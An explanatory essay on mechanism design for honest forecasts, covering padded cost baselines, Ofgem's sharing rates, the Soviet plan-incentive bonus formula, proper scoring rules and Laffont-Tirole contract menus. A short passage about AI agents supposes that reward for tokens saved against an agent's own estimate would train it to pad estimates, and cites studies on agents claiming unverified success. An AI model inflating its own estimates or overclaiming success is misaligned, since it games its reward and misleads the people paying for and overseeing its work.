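# Mechanism design for truthful baseline reporting: plan incentives, menus of contracts and yardstick competition

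## Why rewarding savings against a forecast invites padding

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who have their own aims and know things the rule-writer does not. One of its most practical problems is how to pay for savings. A saving is the difference between what something cost and what it would otherwise have cost, but only the actual cost appears in the accounts. The cost that would otherwise have been incurred, the *baseline*, usually comes from a forecast, and the party best able to make that forecast is often the one that will collect the reward.

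Suppose a contractor expects a job to cost 100. The client reimburses the actual cost and adds a bonus of half of any amount by which that cost falls below the contractor's own estimate. If the cost exceeds the estimate, the contractor bears half of the excess. A contractor that reports 100 and spends 100 earns no bonus. If it reports 120 and does the same work for 100, it shows a saving of 20 and keeps 10. The client then pays 110 for a job that cost 100 and gets nothing for the extra 10. The extra 20 in the estimate is *padding*, which means reporting a higher cost, or a lower output, than one expects.

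The bonus is *s*(*b* − *c*), where *b* is the baseline, *c* is the final cost and *s* is the *sharing rate*, the fraction of any underspending that the contractor keeps and of any overspending that it bears. Raising *b* by one unit raises the bonus by *s*, whatever the value of *c*.

| Final cost | Bonus after reporting 100 | Bonus after reporting 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 15 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |
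| 110 | −5 | 5 |

The padded report earns the contractor 10 more in every row. A contractor with only a vague idea of its costs therefore gains from padding as surely as one that knows them exactly, and also gets some insurance against an overrun. Padding does not weaken the incentive to cut costs, since reducing the cost from 100 to 90 earns 5 under either report. A contractor that pads may work just as hard as an honest one, so the client will not detect padding by watching the work.

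Lowering the sharing rate weakens the incentive to pad the forecast, but it also weakens the incentive to save. At a rate of 10 per cent, padding of 20 earns the contractor only 2, but a real saving of 10 earns only 1, and the contractor may decide that the saving is not worth the trouble.

### The same arithmetic in other settings

When the target is for output, a manager pads the forecast by understating what the factory can make. Martin Weitzman's *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) describes a manager who earns a bonus for beating such a target. If the factory can make 100 units, the manager gains by persuading the planners that it can make only about 80. The planners know this and hire experts to assess the factory, but they still end up arguing with the manager over a number they are never sure of.

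British gas networks are in a very similar position to the contractor. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, sets each company a spending allowance for several years ahead and splits any under- or overspending between the company and its customers. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Consultation* (2023) puts the company's share under the price control then in force at 50 per cent for three of the four gas distributors and 49 per cent for the other. The rate for gas distribution remains 50 per cent under the current settlement, according to *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations*, a summary by the economic consultancy Oxera. If a distributor's forecast raises its allowance by £20 million and its costs don't change, the company therefore gains £10 million.

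Ofgem can cut the companies' forecasts. According to Oxera, it allowed 85 per cent of the baseline spending that companies requested across the three sectors in the current settlement, after proposing 74 per cent in its draft. Ofgem has also varied the sharing rate. Under the previous control, it applied 50 per cent to costs it could estimate with confidence and 15 per cent to costs for which it relied on the company's information. It then averaged the two for each company, which gave one electricity transmission company a rate of 33 per cent. The lower rate weakens the incentive to pad the costs that are easiest to pad, but it also weakens the incentive to save on them.

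Cutting every forecast penalises honest contractors, who then have to pad to protect themselves. If the client in the first example learns to expect padding and subtracts 20 from every estimate, a contractor that honestly reports 100 receives a baseline of 80, spends 100 and loses 10. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, found the same spiral in corporate budgeting: subordinates understate what they can do, superiors overstate it to compensate, and the information that the budget was supposed to collect is lost. In one company Jensen describes, each division head looked for a forecast that was easy to achieve but not so ridiculous as to infuriate the chief executive.

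A carbon project that sells credits for emissions avoided has the same interest in a high forecast of emissions "without the project".

The newest setting is the AI agent, a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps and calls on other software. The model reads and writes text in *tokens*, each about a word or part of a word, and providers usually charge by the token. Developers train such models partly by reward. A program or a judge scores each attempt at a task, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. Often a single score covers the whole run, as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Suppose the score counted tokens saved against the agent's own estimate. A run that used 100,000 tokens after estimating 120,000 would outscore an otherwise identical run that estimated 100,000. Training would then strengthen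 the habit of estimating high, whether or not the model had anything like an intention to deceive.

The claim that rewarding savings invites padding is a deduction from the incentive. The available measurements don't test it, because they come from settings where the agents had nothing to gain from a high figure. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models inspected 500 coding tasks and predicted their own token use before starting, and every model tended to guess too low. In *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated how much of a budget the rest of the work would need in four kinds of task. In all twenty pairings of model and task, the model underestimated more often than it overestimated. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies.

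It is less clear whether AI agents would pad their forecasts. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models an agent that receives a bonus when it claims success. If nobody verifies the claim, the agent does best to report success every time, however small the bonus. This result assumes that the agent maximises its payment, which trained models may not do. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) simulated a firm in which one language model played a founder, a manager and two traders. The traders rarely misreported, even when false reports could have affected their budgets. One simulation with one model is thin evidence, but it is enough reason to test whether AI agents pad rather than assume that they do.

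### Principals, agents and the price of honesty

Economists call the party that sets the reward the *principal*, and the party that reports, acts and is eligible for the reward the *agent*. The client, the planner and the regulator are principals; the contractor, the factory manager and the gas company are agents. (The term "AI agent" comes from computing, but in the cases above the AI is also an agent in the economist's sense.) The agent's *private information* is what the agent knows and the principal does not. In the standard theory of regulation, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) summarises, the regulator sees what the firm spent, but not how efficient the firm was to begin with or how hard its managers worked to reduce the cost. A cost of 100 could therefore come from an efficient firm whose managers made little effort or an inefficient one whose managers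 worked hard.

A scheme is *incentive compatible* if the agent does best under it by reporting what it believes. Leonid Hurwicz introduced the term in the early 1970s (Novikov 2026, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*). Formally, the truthful report must pay at least as much as any other report, whatever the agent might privately know. (With several agents, the strict version requires this whatever the others report, and a weaker version requires it only on average.) The contractor's scheme fails this condition badly. If the true expected cost is 100 and the contractor reports *r*, the expected bonus is ½(*r* − 100). This rises with *r*, so the contractor does best by reporting the highest cost the client will believe.

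A principal can get an honest report, but usually has to pay for it. The profit that an agent earns only because the principal does not know its true costs is its *information rent*. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, takes a model from Antle and Eppen that shows why a principal may choose to pay this rent. A division manager knows what a project will cost, headquarters does not, and the manager keeps any money left over. Suppose the project brings in 150 and costs either 100 or 120. If headquarters always provides 120, the manager has no reason to lie, headquarters clears 30, and a manager whose cost is 100 keeps 20 as rent. If headquarters instead refuses to fund anything above 100, it pays no rent but loses a worthwhile project whenever the cost is 120. It then clears 50 if the cost is low and nothing if it is high, so refusing is more profitable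 only if the chance of a low cost exceeds 60 per cent.

Regulators face a similar choice. Reimbursing every cost in full would eliminate the firm's rent but also, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, its reason to economise. In Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's theory, the best available scheme leaves some rent to every type of firm except the least efficient. An incentive-compatible scheme therefore stops the agent from profiting by misreporting what it knows and gives the principal a number it can use, but the agent may still profit from that knowledge.

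### Before the target and after it

Padding happens before the target is set, when the agent understates what it can do. Weitzman called this the static problem and distinguished it from a dynamic problem, in which the agent limits what it actually produces. Planners use this year's results to choose next year's target, so a factory that beats its quota by a wide margin can expect a higher one, and it holds back to avoid this.

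Suppose that the contractor does the same job every year against a baseline of 100, and could hold the cost at 90 through extra effort that it counts as a cost of 3 a year. If the baseline stays fixed, the contractor earns a bonus of 5 each year, so the effort is worthwhile. If the client resets the baseline each year to the previous year's cost, the contractor earns the bonus only once but must repeat the effort every year. Over five years it would collect 5 for effort that costs it 15, so it does better to leave the cost at 100. This *ratchet effect* arises even when nobody misreports anything, and a rule that secures honest forecasts within a single year does not remove it. Weitzman made the same point about the Soviet reform he was analysing. In his view, the reform made the dynamic problem less acute only because planners meant to leave targets and bonus rates alone for five years.

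In practice the two problems often occur together. Conversable Economist's *The Nobel Prize to Jean Tirole* (2014) describes how a firm under a price cap is tempted to persuade the regulator that its costs are high, cut them once the cap is in place, enjoy a few years of high profits, and plead high costs again at the renewal. To an outsider, those profits look much like the reward for good management. Jamasb (2020), in *Incentive Regulation of Electricity and Gas*, quotes Ofgem's 2019 view that when returns across a whole sector fall well outside expectations, the more likely causes are companies exploiting what they know, forecasting errors or a badly calibrated price control. Profit figures alone do not show which of these faults is responsible.

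### Why the principal still needs the forecast

The principal could avoid this problem by no longer basing pay on forecasts. Jensen recommends that companies keep budgets for planning but take them out of the pay formula, and let pay rise in a straight line with results. For example, the client could offer the contractor 60 minus half of the final cost. If the final cost is 100, the contractor receives 10 whatever it forecast, so it gains nothing by padding.

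But the client still has to choose the fixed sum of 60. If the job is really going to cost 130, the formula gives −5 and the contractor will turn it down. If it is going to cost 60, the contractor collects 30 without making any effort to save. A client that has bought the same job many times can set a sensible figure from experience. One that is buying something new will have to ask the contractor, who can then pad the estimate to get a larger fixed sum.

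The larger difficulty is that other people need the forecast. Weitzman conceded that paying on output alone would solve both of his problems, and thought it might be enough where nobody has to coordinate. In a planned economy, one factory's output is another's input, so a shortfall can be a disaster and an unexpected surplus is practically worthless. Private firms have the same problem. Jensen describes a beverage company whose regional head of sales forecast low demand so that the forecast would be easy to beat. The operations staff believed the figure, and the whole region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season. Jensen's remedy would have removed the manager's reason to lie, but it would not have rewarded the manager for working to produce the good forecast that the operations staff needed.

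Sometimes the principal is paying mainly for the forecast. In Weitzman's example, a government hires a firm to build a pilot nuclear reactor chiefly to learn what such reactors cost, and wants to know as early as possible because other policies depend on the answer. Regulated networks also need figures in advance. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations overview* (2025) explains that the regulator sets revenues upfront so that companies can raise money and plan their investment. For AI agents, Bai and colleagues note that an estimate made before the work begins lets the user decide whether the task is worth its likely price, and lets the provider design price tiers, enforce budget caps and warn of a large bill.

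### Possible remedies

A principal that needs the forecast can pay the contractor less for a higher one, so that a contractor that reports 120 instead of 100 loses more from the higher report than it gains from the apparent saving. The Soviet bonus rule that Weitzman analysed works this way. Laffont and Tirole instead propose offering a choice of contracts. One might combine a large share of any savings with a demanding baseline, and another a small share with generous reimbursement. If the principal has set the terms correctly, a contractor that expects a cost of 100 prefers the first and one that expects 120 prefers the second, so the principal can infer the expected cost from the choice.

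The principal can also base the baseline on what comparable agents spent, so that the agent's own estimate no longer affects its pay. To stop agents from holding back, it can promise to leave the baseline unchanged for a long time, as Ofgem does for five years. But this promise makes padding the opening forecast more profitable. If padding the baseline by 20 earns the contractor 10 a year, it earns 50 over five years. Finally, the principal can randomly select some cases and measure what happens in them without the reward, which gives it a baseline that doesn't come from an interested party.

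## The Soviet bonus formula that rewards an honest target

In 1971 the Soviet government introduced a bonus rule that let each factory raise or lower its target and paid more for meeting a higher one. This is a *plan-incentive scheme*, in which the bonus depends on both the target the agent chooses and how the result compares with it. Weitzman reduced the rule to three stages and three bonus rates.

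### Three stages and three rates

In the preliminary stage, the planners use what they know to give the factory a tentative target *t*₀ and a tentative bonus *B*₀ for meeting it. They also announce the rates α, β and γ. In the planning stage, the factory chooses its own target *t*. The bonus for meeting the target rises by β for each unit that *t* is above *t*₀ and falls by β for each unit that *t* is below *t*₀. In the implementation stage, the factory produces *y*. It receives α for each unit above its chosen target and loses γ for each unit below it.

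If *y* is at least *t*: bonus = *B*₀ + β(*t* − *t*₀) + α(*y* − *t*)

If *y* is less than *t*: bonus = *B*₀ + β(*t* − *t*₀) − γ(*t* − *y*)

The rates must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. Suppose a factory knows it can make exactly 100 units. Its bonus is largest if it sets a target of 100. If it sets a target of 99, it loses β in the planning stage and recovers only α when it makes the hundredth unit. If it sets a target of 101, it gains β in the planning stage but then loses γ because it falls one unit short.

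A real factory does not know its output in advance. Let *P* be the chance that output reaches the target. Raising the target by one unit adds β for certain. If output reaches the new target, the change costs α, because that unit no longer counts as a surplus. If output falls short, the change costs γ. The factory should therefore keep raising the target as long as β exceeds α*P* + γ(1 − *P*), and stop when the two are equal. At that point

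*P* = (γ − β) / (γ − α).

The planners can set this chance through the rates. Soviet standards required γ to be at least 30 per cent above β, and α at least 30 per cent below it. If both gaps are exactly 30 per cent, the ratio is one half, and the factory chooses its median output as its target, the level it is as likely to beat as to miss.

For example, suppose the rates are 7, 10 and 13, the tentative target is 90 and the tentative bonus is 500. The factory believes it is equally likely to make 80, 100 or 120 units.

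| Actual output | Bonus with a target of 80 | Bonus with a target of 100 | Bonus with a target of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 340 | 280 |
| 100 | 540 | 600 | 540 |
| 120 | 680 | 740 | 800 |
| Average | 540 | 560 | 540 |

A target of 100 earns the highest expected bonus, and naming 80 or 120 costs the factory 20 on average. The best target is the point where the chance of reaching it falls past one half. With only three possible outputs, no target has exactly an even chance, but the chance drops from two-thirds at 100 to one-third just above it. The loss from misreporting is less than 4 per cent of the expected bonus, so a manager with another reason to prefer a low target may well accept it.

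### A piece rate minus a penalty for error

A little algebra shows why the rule works. The bonus can take a different form, with the same value in every case:

bonus = (*B*₀ − β*t*₀) + β*y* − penalty,

where the penalty is (β − α) for each unit by which output exceeds the target, and (γ − β) for each unit by which it falls short. In the example, the bonus is 10 times output, minus 400, minus 3 for every unit of error in either direction.

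The term in brackets is a constant that the factory's report does not affect. The next term is a piece rate that pays β for each unit the factory actually makes. Only the penalty depends on the chosen target, so the best the factory can do with its report is to try to forecast well.

Hildebrandt (1976), in *The U.S. Versus the Soviet Incentive Models*, recognised this as a shopkeeper's problem of deciding how much stock to order. Setting the target too high is like carrying unsold goods, at a cost of γ − β per unit, and setting it too low is like running out, at a cost of β − α per unit. A shop orders a lot of stock if it loses little on unsold goods and a lot on missed sales. Likewise, a factory sets an ambitious target if γ is only slightly above β.

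Statisticians call a rule that grades a forecast against the outcome a *scoring rule*. The rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by giving their real opinion. The Soviet penalty is the standard scoring rule for a *quantile*, a figure that the outcome has a specified chance of reaching. An honest target can therefore differ from the factory's central estimate. If the planners raise γ from 13 to 19, the required chance becomes three-quarters, and the same factory with the same beliefs names 80 instead of 100. The lower target is not padding, because the new rates reward a safer number. Since the planners set those rates, they know that the factory sees a three-quarters chance of reaching it.

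A planner who wants to add up the targets of many factories may prefer each factory to report its mean expected output rather than its median. Suppose each of 100 factories thinks it is equally likely to make 80, 100 or 150 units. The median for each is 100 but the mean is 110, so their median targets add up to 10,000 when the planner should expect 11,000. Penalising the square of the error, at the same rate in both directions, gives each factory a reason to report its mean. The expected squared error equals the variance of output plus the square of the gap between the report and the mean. The report doesn't affect the variance, so the factory minimises its expected penalty by reporting the mean.

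There is a general recipe for eliciting a mean. Take any function *G* that curves upwards, and pay an agent that reports *r*

*G*(*r*) + *G*′(*r*)(*y* − *r*).

If an agent with true mean *m* reports *r*, its expected pay is the height at *m* of the line that touches the curve at *r*. That line lies below the curve everywhere except at *r*, so the agent expects the most pay when it reports *m*. With *G*(*r*) = *r*²/20, a factory whose mean is 110 expects 605 if it reports 110 and 600 if it reports 100. Osband and Reichelstein (1985), in *Information-eliciting compensation schemes*, studied payments that elicit an agent's information in this way. Each report selects a fixed sum and a piece rate, so the scheme is also a menu of contracts. Holmstrom (1982), in *Design of incentive schemes and the new Soviet Incentive model*, treated the Soviet rule as part of the wider problem of designing such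 schemes.

### The tentative target is still worth fighting over

The factory cannot change the constant *B*₀ − β*t*₀ once the planners have announced it, but it may be able to influence it beforehand. If it persuades them to lower the tentative target from 90 to 80 and leave the tentative bonus at 500, its bonus rises by 100, whatever it later reports or produces. That is five times what it would lose by misreporting its own target in the example.

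Managers therefore still have an incentive to understate their capacity in the preliminary stage. The model avoids this problem by assuming that the planners set the tentative figures from their own knowledge. In the previous section's contractor example, the tentative target corresponds to the baseline, and the chosen target to a separate forecast. The rule gives the principal an honest forecast, but the principal must get the baseline from another source.

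### Caution and effort

The formula for *P* assumes that the factory cares only about its average bonus. In the table, a target of 100 can leave the manager with as little as 340, while a target of 80 never pays less than 400. A manager who needs at least 400 will name 80 and accept 20 less on average. Weitzman found that risk-averse managers meet their target with a probability of at least (γ − β)/(γ − α). Planners who do not know how cautious the manager is therefore cannot tell exactly which quantile the target represents.

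*The New Soviet Incentive Model: Comment* (Snowberger, 1977) examined risk aversion, a more general treatment of effort and factories with several objectives. It also began to analyse what happens when planners adjust later targets to past results. Ekern (1979), in a comment with the same title, showed that the best response to a change in the rates depends critically on how the manager's aversion to risk varies with income. Planners who change a rate to get a safer or bolder target therefore need to know about the manager's attitude to risk as well as about the factory.

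Suppose the factory can make up a shortfall by working harder, and would give up as much as γ′ of its bonus to avoid the effort of producing each extra unit. If γ′ is greater than γ, the factory accepts the penalty and nothing changes. If γ′ is smaller, it always works hard enough to reach the target, and γ′ replaces γ in the formula.

If γ′ is 11 in the example, the ratio falls to one quarter and the best target rises to 120. The factory delivers 120 every time, doing extra work when things go badly. After subtracting the cost of that work, it earns an average of 580, compared with about 573 if it sets a target of 100 and makes up the shortfalls. If γ′ were below β, each further unit promised would earn the factory more than it cost to make, so the factory would keep raising its target until the work became harder.

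For planners who need to know what will arrive, a promise the factory keeps is better than a forecast it misses half the time. But the target of 120 no longer measures what the factory would have made with ordinary effort, so a principal cannot use it as the baseline for calculating improvement over that output.

### Choosing the rates

Weitzman proposes basing the rates on what output is worth to the economy. The rate β should reflect the value of one more unit promised in advance, α the value of one more unit produced unexpectedly, and γ the loss from being one unit short without warning. If the planners do this, the target that is best for the factory is also best for the economy. Shortfalls of raw materials and basic components do the most damage, so γ should be high for these goods and their targets should be cautious.

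If effort does not matter, multiplying all three rates by the same number leaves the best target unchanged. If effort does matter, the rates should equal the social values, not just be proportional to them, so that the factory gains as much from an extra unit as the economy does. As of 1976, Soviet planners had shown no sign of having seriously studied how to set the rates.

The cost of the bonuses is another difficulty. Miller and Murrell, in *Limitations on the Use of Information Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations*, concluded that if managers' effort matters, or if the planners count bonuses as a cost, there may be no scheme that both secures honest reports and gives the planners the best result by their own measure. In the example, dividing the rates by ten, to 0.7, 1 and 1.3, still makes 100 the best target and saves money. Planners who cared only about the forecast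 and the wage bill would want to keep cutting the rates as long as they stayed above zero. But a manager who values the effort of producing one more unit at 5 will produce it at a piece rate of 10 but not at a piece rate of 1.

Miller and Murrell's later article, *The Applicability of Information-Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations*, raised an objection about fairness. Only one bonus function delivers an efficient outcome, and that function also fixes how much each manager earns. Planners who care about the distribution of income have to add it to their objective, and then they can no longer find an optimal bonus function.

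The objection mattered in practice in the Soviet Union, where the authorities had adjusted earlier incentive schemes to reduce the gaps between enterprises' bonus funds. If factories expect such adjustments, they no longer respond to the published rates, because a high bonus this year may bring less generous terms the next.

### Forecasting a cost

Weitzman notes in the article's last footnote that the same rule works for a contractor's cost estimate if *y* is the negative of cost. The contractor then earns β for each unit its forecast is below the client's tentative figure. It also earns α for each unit it spends below its forecast, and pays γ for each unit it spends above it.

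The contractor from the previous section expects a job to cost 100. The client sets a tentative figure of 110, attaches no bonus to meeting it, and uses rates of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65.

| Forecast | Actual spending | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 |
| 120 | 100 | 2 |
| 120 | 120 | −5 |

Under the simple sharing contract, padding the estimate by 20 earned the contractor an extra 10. Under this formula, the contractor loses 3 by doing so, because naming the higher forecast gives up 10 and the apparent saving recovers only 7.

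The last row of the table covers a different kind of misbehaviour, in which the contractor pads the forecast and then spends the padding. A bonus for accuracy alone, such as 10 minus half the gap between forecast and cost, would not deter this. Such a bonus suits a weather forecaster, who cannot change the weather, but a contractor can raise the cost to match the forecast.

Suppose the job, done without waste, will cost 80, 100 or 120 with equal probability. If the contractor forecasts 100, it misses by 20 whenever the job costs 120. If it forecasts 120, it can raise its spending to 120 every time and collect the full bonus. It gains from doing this even if the extra spending is useless to it, and gains more if the money buys better equipment or an easier schedule. The client pays an average of 20 more for the job, even though every forecast is accurate.

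A positive α counters this by letting the contractor keep part of what it does not spend. If the contractor forecasts 120 when the necessary cost is 100, it loses 3 of its bonus by padding the forecast, and it would lose another 7 by spending the remaining 20.

How well this works depends on *v*, the value to the contractor of each extra unit it spends. If *v* is below α, the contractor returns whatever it does not need. If *v* lies between α and β, it spends up to its forecast, and *v* replaces α in the formula for *P*. With *v* at 0.40, for example, it pads a little, choosing a forecast that has a 60 per cent chance of covering the necessary cost instead of 50 per cent. If *v* is above β, every unit of padding is worth more than it costs, and the contractor pads as far as the client will let it. A client that set α to zero to make padding as unprofitable as possible would leave the contractor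 no reason to return unspent money.

The idea also suited American defense procurement. According to Hildebrandt, a Defense Department group evaluated about $27 billion of contracts with several incentives between 1967 and 1970. The usual contract rewarded the contractor's actual performance and charged it a share of the development cost, but attached no reward to the target. Hildebrandt proposed letting the contractor choose a performance target as well, because the government must train maintenance crews and make other preparations before it knows how well the equipment will work. If the government's later costs are approximated by straight lines, the extended contract has the same form as the Soviet rule, with all three rates multiplied by the contractor's share of the development cost. A contractor that bears half of that cost should therefore receive half of the government's savings.

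### What became of the reform

The 1971 reform was compulsory for every enterprise, though they adopted it gradually during the five-year plan. By 1976, Weitzman had seen scattered reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding the procedure and that planners were unsure how strictly to apply it when circumstances changed.

Kushnirsky (1982), who worked at an institute of Gosplan, the state planning committee, for almost 14 years before emigrating, describes a rule of the same general form in *Soviet Planning*. Under this rule, in use from 1973, the five-year plan set a target for each year, but the enterprise's annual plan could differ from it. Fixed coefficients turned the difference into a larger or smaller bonus fund. The five-year figure served as the tentative target and the annual plan as the chosen one.

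The bonus system was much more complicated in practice than the formula. Several indicators affected the fund at once, including output growth, profitability, labour productivity and the share of products with a state seal of quality. Enterprises in the same industry could work under different systems, and the rates for the same target varied substantially over time. An enterprise could also make up for failure on one indicator with success on another, and its managers could draw on about 30 special bonus funds to compensate for penalties. All of this made the effective γ smaller than the γ in the formula.

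The government changed the rates in January 1977 with a statute on "counterplans", in which enterprises volunteered to exceed their five-year targets. For 1978 to 1980, the statute (in English in the Joint Publications Research Service's *Translations on USSR Economic Affairs*, 1977) doubled the rate at which a higher pledge increased the bonus fund and cut the rate for output above the pledge by at least 30 per cent. An enterprise that missed its pledge but met the five-year target would lose money from the fund, also at double the normal rate.

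If the normal rate is 10, then β is 20, α is at most 7, and γ is 20, which breaks the condition that γ must exceed β. The ratio (γ − β)/(γ − α) falls to zero, and an enterprise's fund loses nothing if the enterprise pledges the most it could conceivably produce. Suppose the five-year target is 80 and output will be 80, 100 or 120 with equal chances. A pledge of 120 adds an average of 400 to the fund, and a pledge of 100 adds about 313. A pledge of 150 also adds 400, so planners learn very little from the pledge. As other safeguards, ministries reviewed and corrected the counterplans, and the statute reduced the personal bonuses of staff whose enterprise fell short of its pledge.

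The government was trying to revive a declining practice. The number of enterprises drawing up counterplans fell from 16,900 in 1975 to 13,700 in 1976. A secretary of the central trade union council blamed weak rewards for high pledges and slow reviews by ministries, in an interview that the Joint Publications Research Service translated along with the statute. But 1976 was also the first year of a new five-year plan, with new targets to exceed, so the rewards may not fully explain the fall.

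A more basic problem was that the model takes the factory's inputs and mix of products as given, but a Soviet factory that accepted a high target could ask for more labour and materials to meet it. Hildebrandt extended the model to a factory that chooses its inputs and bears a share *s* of their cost. In the simplest version, the factory adds inputs until β times the extra output from one more rouble of cost equals *s*. If *s* is close to zero, the factory wants more of any input that raises output at all. This fits Kushnirsky's complaint that incentives for high targets led only to a demand for more and more resources, because managers did not pay for waste out of their own pockets.

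Gosplan meanwhile kept looking for a way to judge from outside the enterprise whether a target was demanding enough. Kushnirsky regards this work as an admission that enterprises had not responded to incentives by setting high targets. The work began in the late 1960s, so the incentives in question were the bonuses introduced in 1965, not the 1971 rule. But it continued throughout the 1970s and ended with official instructions in 1980, which suggests that the planners still did not trust the targets that enterprises chose for themselves.

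The Soviet record is a poor test of the formula because enterprises faced several formulas at once and the rates changed. Under the 1977 statute, the rates also removed the fund's penalty for promising too much. The record does show how much a government has to hold steady for the formula to apply.

### A parallel theory in Moscow

While Western economists were analysing the Soviet bonus rule, a group in Moscow was developing its own theory of the same kind of problem. According to Novikov, V. N. Burkov of the Institute of Control Sciences founded this *theory of active systems* in 1969. An active system is an organisation in which a governing body sets plans and rewards for subordinates who have their own aims.

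Burkov's central idea was the *fair play principle*. The planner asks each subordinate for information and then assigns it the plan that would be best for it if that information were true, so a subordinate that lies gets a plan suited to somebody else. In the earlier example, the factory would report its chances of making 80, 100 or 120 units, and the planners would use the announced rates to find the target with the highest expected bonus for the factory. If it reported its real chances, it would get a target of 100, which it would have picked for itself.

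Under a fair play mechanism, the planner gives each subordinate the plan that is best for it according to its own report, chosen from a set that the report cannot change. In 1985 Burkov and Enaleev proved that truthful reporting is always a subordinate's best policy, whatever the others report, exactly when the mechanism has this form. The Soviet bonus rule has this form only if the factory cannot influence the tentative target or the rates. With a single subordinate, the planner never loses by using only fair play mechanisms. With several, Burkov's school has proved this only for particular classes of mechanism.

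The two traditions developed with very little contact. The papers by Weitzman, Holmström and others on Soviet targets and bonuses do not cite Burkov's school, and a 2021 survey by the school cites none of them. Burkov's theory did reach Soviet industry. Novikov reports that in the 1980s a group in Kazakhstan worked with the Moscow institute to develop incentive-compatible planning mechanisms and put them to use at nonferrous metal plants.

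## Menus of cost-sharing contracts

The Soviet rule offered every factory the same three rates, whatever target it chose. In a *menu of contracts*, the sharing rate can vary along with the target. The client publishes several payment rules and the contractor picks one. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) presents the best-known theory of such menus. A contractor that expects low costs picks a high sharing rate, because it expects to underspend and wants to keep the savings. One that expects high costs picks a low rate, so that the client covers most of an overrun.

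### Why the low-cost contractor keeps a profit

Suppose a job would cost either 100 or 110 with ordinary effort. The two figures are equally likely, and only the contractor knows which is right. The contractor can cut the cost by *y* by working harder, but the extra effort is as bad for it as losing *y*²/40. A cut of 10 therefore takes effort worth 2.5, and a cut of 20 takes effort worth 10. A contractor that keeps everything it saves will cut the cost by 20, because any further saving would take more effort than it is worth. One that keeps half will cut the cost by 10.

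The client offers the contractor a choice between a fixed price of 95 and a payment of 52.5 plus half of the actual cost. The profits below are net of the cost of the job and the contractor's own effort.

| Contract | If the job would cost 100 | If the job would cost 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 95 | Spends 80, profit 5 | Spends 90, profit −5 |
| 52.5 plus half of the cost | Spends 90, profit 5 | Spends 100, profit 0 |

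The high-cost contractor chooses the cost-sharing contract. The low-cost contractor earns 5 under either contract, so a slightly higher fixed price is enough to make it choose the fixed-price contract.

That profit of 5 is the low-cost contractor's information rent. If the client lowered the fixed price to take it back, the contractor would switch to the shared contract. It would then make the same cut of 10 as a high-cost contractor, finish the job for 10 less and keep half the difference. The rent therefore equals the cost gap multiplied by the sharing rate in the high-cost contract.

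The client can reduce the rent only by lowering that rate, which also gives the high-cost contractor less reason to save. With a rate of zero, the rent disappears and the client pays 90 or 110, an average of 100. With a rate of one half, it pays 95 or 102.5, an average of 98.75, which is the lowest average possible with two contracts of this kind. If the chance of a low cost were two-thirds or more, the client would do best to reimburse the high-cost contractor in full and forgo savings from it. Laffont and Tirole (1988) describe this as a trade-off between learning from the choice of contract and getting efficient production afterwards.

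A single contract for both contractors would do worse. The best one has a sharing rate of 75 per cent, costs the client about 99.4 on average and leaves the low-cost contractor a profit of 7.5. Toulouse School of Economics' *Pouvoir de marché et régulation* likewise criticizes compromise contracts for leaving needlessly high profits with firms that can easily cut their costs.

*Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) describes two reasons economists have given why a regulator should mind paying rent to a firm. In Laffont and Tirole's approach, the money comes from taxes, which distort the economy. The survey cites Laffont's suggestion that raising a dollar costs taxpayers about $1.30 in developed countries. The other approach, which follows Baron and Myerson, leads to similar menus but assumes instead that the regulator cares more about consumers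 than about the firm's profit.

Some rent is still unavoidable, and Tirole (2018) advises regulators to plan for it. If a regulator takes back the high profit a firm earns on a fixed-price contract, firms have no reason to choose that contract the next time. Tirole therefore recommends a regulator that can commit to the terms it offers and is independent of both politicians and the industry. The regulator also needs to monitor quality carefully, because a firm that keeps all of its savings can profit by lowering quality.

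### Deriving a truthful menu

With many possible costs, the client can offer a separate contract for each forecast. Suppose that it reimburses the actual cost *c* and pays, on top of that,

*T*(*f*) + *s*(*f*)(*b* − *c*).

Here *f* is the contractor's forecast, *s*(*f*) is the sharing rate for that forecast, and *T*(*f*) is a fixed payment. The client supplies the baseline *b*, which does not depend on the forecast.

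If the contractor really expects a cost of *m*, it expects to receive *T*(*f*) + *s*(*f*)(*b* − *m*). Raising the forecast slightly changes this at the rate *T*′(*f*) + *s*′(*f*)(*b* − *m*). For honesty to be the best choice, the rate of change must be zero when *f* equals *m*, so the client needs

*T*′(*f*) = −*s*′(*f*)(*b* − *f*).

Substituting this back gives *s*′(*f*)(*f* − *m*) as the rate of change of expected pay with the forecast. If the sharing rate falls as the forecast rises, *s*′ is negative. Expected pay then rises until the forecast reaches *m* and falls after that, so the honest forecast gives the highest expected pay. If the sharing rate rose with the forecast, the honest forecast would give the lowest. Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987), in *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, give the general version of the two conditions, which tie the payments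 to the rates and require the rates to move in a single direction.

An honest contractor's profit, plotted against its expected cost, is a falling curve whose steepness at each point is the sharing rate. Since the rate falls as costs rise, the curve flattens out, and each contract is a straight line that touches it at one point. Evans (2010) explains that a buyer can replace any payment rule of this shape with a menu of its tangents. The previous section used the same construction to elicit a mean. A contractor on a straight-line contract cares only about its average cost, so it reports its expected cost, whereas a Soviet factory would report a quantile.

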